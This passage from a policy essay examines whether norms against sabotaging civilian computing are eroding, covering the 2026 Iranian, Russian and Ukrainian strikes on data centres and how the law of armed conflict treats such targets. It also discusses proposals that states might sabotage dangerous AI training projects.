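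Conduct after 2015 looks worse for the norm. On 23 December 2015, the day the UN General Assembly endorsed the expert group's report, hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine in an attack that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany, two Israeli legal scholars, examined eleven prominent cyber operations from 2013 to 2017 and found that governments seldom discussed them in terms of international law.

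Stuxnet did not necessarily teach Russia to attack power grids. In 2007, three years before anyone discovered Stuxnet, Estonia suffered a large wave of cyberattacks that were widely blamed on Russians. Russia had its own reasons to attack Ukraine, and it denied doing so instead of citing the American precedent. The record after Stuxnet supports the idea that secrecy preserves the written rule, but gives little reason to think the rule restrains anyone who expects to get away with breaking it.

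### The open attacks of 2026

Iran attacked computing sites openly in March 2026. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iranian drones disabled two of the three zones in Amazon's cloud region in the United Arab Emirates, and one zone in Bahrain. Amazon keeps its zones apart so that a single accident can't stop them all, but a customer with data in one of the disabled UAE zones and its backup in the other could lose both. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* records structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore access to data held only at two of the sites, though most customers had recovered elsewhere from backups or surviving copies.

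More attacks followed on both sides. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, cites reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centres in the city, one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. According to Georgia Tech, another drone reportedly hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle site in Dubai the next day.

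Russia began a campaign of its own in mid-September. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) quotes the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, which thinks the Kremlin was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield. Ukraine replied in October. These are some of the main strikes:

| Date | Attacker | Target | Reported result |
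|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Russia | Datagroup data centre, Kyiv | Damage, but services continued from backup sites |
| 26 September | Russia | Cosmonova data centre, Kyiv | It shut down, interrupting several television channels |
| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex data centre, Sasovo | Ukraine knocked out a site with two of Yandex's three supercomputers |
| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex data centre, Kaluga | Ukraine knocked out the site |
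| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex data centre, Vladimir | Damage to five of nine buildings |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank data centre and AI hub, Balakovo | The drones hit a site still under construction |
| 18 October | Ukraine | Data centre serving the social network VKontakte, St Petersburg | The company gave few details |
| 19 October | Russia | Datagroup data centre | The missile destroyed the equipment beyond restoration |

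Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) gives the details of the September strikes. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) lists the Ukrainian attacks, and Militarnyi's *Strike on Yandex Data Center* (2026) describes satellite images of the Vladimir site. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) reported that Datagroup itself announced the 19 October loss.

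Benson (2026) writes in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that the attacks on Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, disrupted daily life across the country. Taxi apps, digital wallets and glucose monitors stopped working properly. Courts reportedly postponed hearings. Most experts the Associated Press consulted expected repairs to take months, if not years.

The strikes also delayed AI work. Yandex's supercomputers used American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (The Moscow Times, 2026) notes that the industry was already short of chips and electricity. No publicly known act of covert sabotage has done as much damage to a country's AI industry. But the Council on Foreign Relations expects little effect on the global AI race because Russia was already years behind.

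### When a data centre is a military objective

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all gave reasons for their attacks. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the Amazon strikes and said the facilities supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), from Russian state media, describes the centres that Russia hit in October as supporting Ukraine's forces. Russia also called its campaign a "forced digital detox", which sounds more like a joke about civilians losing the internet than a military purpose. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said his country was responding in kind, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026).

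Under the law of armed conflict, a building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Otherwise it is civilian, and nobody may attack it. The test applies equally to the side that started the war and the side defending itself.

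Just Security explains that, to meet the test, the building itself must serve the armed forces or be certain to do so in future. A contract between a cloud company and an army is not enough. American rules generally require contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on military premises, which makes it less likely that the Gulf centres stored any. An attacker must also establish the military use before it attacks, and treat the building as civilian when in doubt. Iranian state television reversed this order when it said that the purpose of the strikes was "to identify the role" of the centres in supporting the enemy.

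Opinions on the Amazon strikes differ mainly because so little is public. Boulanin, an expert interviewed by Euronews (2026), thought it very likely that the sites were purely civilian and the strikes therefore unlawful. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, accepts that a commercial data centre running military AI may be a lawful target, but finds that the public record does not establish this for the Amazon sites. Buzatu's conclusion is the safest on the available evidence. Iran was obliged to know what the buildings were used for before striking them, and it has given no sign that it did.

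If an army and a bank share a data centre, the whole building can become a target. In the American and Israeli view, an attacker weighing civilian harm against military advantage need not count damage to the bank's servers, at least if it can't hit one part of the building without the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count that damage and would then also have to consider less harmful methods where feasible, such as hacking the army's access instead of bombing the building. *Dual-Purpose Objects*, from the Lieber Institute, a law centre at West Point, assesses the building, the servers and the data separately. According to Just Security, mere inconvenience does not count as civilian harm, so the law gives little weight to a customer losing access to her bank account for a week.

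Ownership is also a poor guide to whether a building is a lawful target. In July 2026 Ukraine struck warehouses of the Russian online retailer Wildberries, which Zelensky said supplied components for drones. Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* argues that each warehouse had to meet the test for a military target by itself, because the warehouses had only a shareholder in common. By the same reasoning, Ukraine would have to say what the Sasovo or Kaluga centre did for Russia's armed forces, and Russia would have to do the same for each Ukrainian centre. Zelensky's remark about responding in kind does not explain what the Russian centres did, and both countries have joined the 1977 treaty that forbids reprisals against civilian objects.

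A frontier training run would seldom meet the test for a military objective, even in wartime. The military advantage must be definite, and the Red Cross commentary that Just Security quotes rules out attacks offering only "potential or indeterminate advantages". Attacking a model because it might transform warfare once it is finished and deployed seems a clear example of seeking a potential advantage. In peacetime, a state would first have to justify using force at all, and the model's possible military value would not be enough.

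Iran has shown less regard for the law in its more recent threats. In October its security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. On 30 November the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, told CNN that Iran could cause "the greatest economic crisis of the century". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*, the threat covered American companies' AI data centres under construction in the region. Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, quotes Rezaei as saying that no American family's wealth would escape the effects.

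In March Iran at least claimed to be attacking the enemy's military support. Rezaei's reported argument is about money, and ordinary economic loss is not a military advantage. The United States cannot easily reject every economic argument, because it counts some industries that sustain a war effort, such as oil, as lawful targets. But extending that category to American families' savings would be a considerable stretch. Iran might return to a military justification if it did attack, so the change in language is only a small sign that the norm is weakening. The threats may still have practical effects. Insurance costs in the Gulf have risen, and the Stargate UAE campus, which Iran has explicitly threatened, is reportedly under review.

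### Did covert sabotage make data centres targets?

There is little evidence that open attacks on computers stopped seeming shocking because states had spent years secretly damaging one another's civilian systems. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked during open wars, and none of the justifications above refers to Stuxnet or any other covert operation.

The wars themselves explain the attacks on data centres better than earlier covert sabotage does. RUSI reads Iran's strikes as an attempt to restore deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies, wearing down their air defences and imposing economic costs. Russia had been bombing Ukraine's power grid for years, and Ukraine had been hitting Russian oil refineries, before either attacked data centres. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn Manual project, wrote in Just Security in July 2026 that attacks on targets not clearly military had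 become "ever more commonplace" in that war. Armies have also come to depend on commercial computing, which would have made data centres attractive targets even without the earlier sabotage of centrifuges.

A weaker connection is possible, because states and their hackers had already attacked data centres through computer networks before 2026. Georgia Tech mentions Ukrainian hackers who destroyed data at a centre linked to the Russian military. Such operations may have helped commanders to think of data centres as targets, but they could have reached the same view from a map of the enemy's infrastructure. To show that sabotage mattered, a historian would need internal records in which officials treated it as a precedent, and no such records are public.

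In future, open attacks could also weaken the norm against covert sabotage. After seeing Yandex's buildings burn, governments may regard a quiet cyberattack on a data centre as mild. Sabotage in peacetime would still be unlawful, but it might cause less outrage than it would have in 2025.

### Will norms adapt to the danger of AI?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a different kind of change, in which growing alarm about superintelligence leads states to accept sabotage as self-preservation. Governments could then justify sabotage fairly easily at home and abroad.

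Norms about preventive attack have changed before. The United States condemned Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor in 1981 but bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That month, Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone. Russia and China condemned the attacks, so the change was only partial, and it had taken 44 years. The change also depended on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, regular inspections and Security Council resolutions that had once ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. No comparable treaty forbids a training run, and there are no inspectors to report violations.

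The comparison with nuclear deterrence also has limits. People got used to the idea of mutual destruction, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but only after the bombing of two cities had shown what the weapons could do. They came to accept the threat of retaliation, but it never became normal during the Cold War for the superpowers to attack each other's missile factories in peacetime.

Covert sabotage also conflicts with the change that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for. A new right requires states to claim it openly, explain its limits and persuade others to agree. A state that denies its sabotage does none of this. If secrecy preserves the old rule by keeping the saboteur from claiming a right, it also prevents a new rule from developing. Governments could publicly argue for a right to stop dangerous AI projects while secretly attacking some, but each time they denied an attack, they would suggest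 that they did not yet believe their own argument.

Current diplomacy is moving towards protecting computing sites. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, sees a new UN forum on digital security as a chance to discuss voluntary norms, particularly for infrastructure that civilians and armed forces share. A government that asked the forum to protect its data centres would find it awkward to defend a right to sabotage those of others.

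### A licence that every state could use

If the United States may sabotage a Chinese project because it feels threatened, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may do the same to an American one, and the last three have much less AI of their own to lose. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified was in the United States, compared with 15 percent in China. General permission to attack AI supercomputers would therefore give America's rivals far more targets than it would give America.

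The number of targets is only a rough measure of vulnerability. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and the University of Oxford, argues that Russia was more exposed than Ukraine in October because sanctions and its own rules had concentrated critical computing at home. Ukraine had moved important government and banking systems abroad in 2022. The United States could absorb a single attack better than Russia because it has many companies and sites and good access to replacement chips. China might struggle to replace advanced chips while American export controls remain in force, so a US official could conclude that an exchange of sabotage would hurt China more than the United States.

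That calculation assumes only two players and a limited exchange. Even a resilient country could suffer badly if several states attacked repeatedly, and much of the American economy now depends on investment in AI, a dependence Rezaei threatened to exploit. American companies also own data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere, which the US government can't protect as well as those at home. The damage would reach other countries too. DIESL found that organisations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova used Yandex's services, and UNIDIR warns that attacks on computing in neutral states could widen a war.

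A narrower licence would be safer for a country with so much to lose. States might agree, for example, that a government could disrupt a project only if the project had passed an agreed threshold and its owner had refused an inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss such limits and support them with verification. But other states would want to see the evidence and would need to know who had acted on it, so a government that used the licence would have to admit the sabotage.
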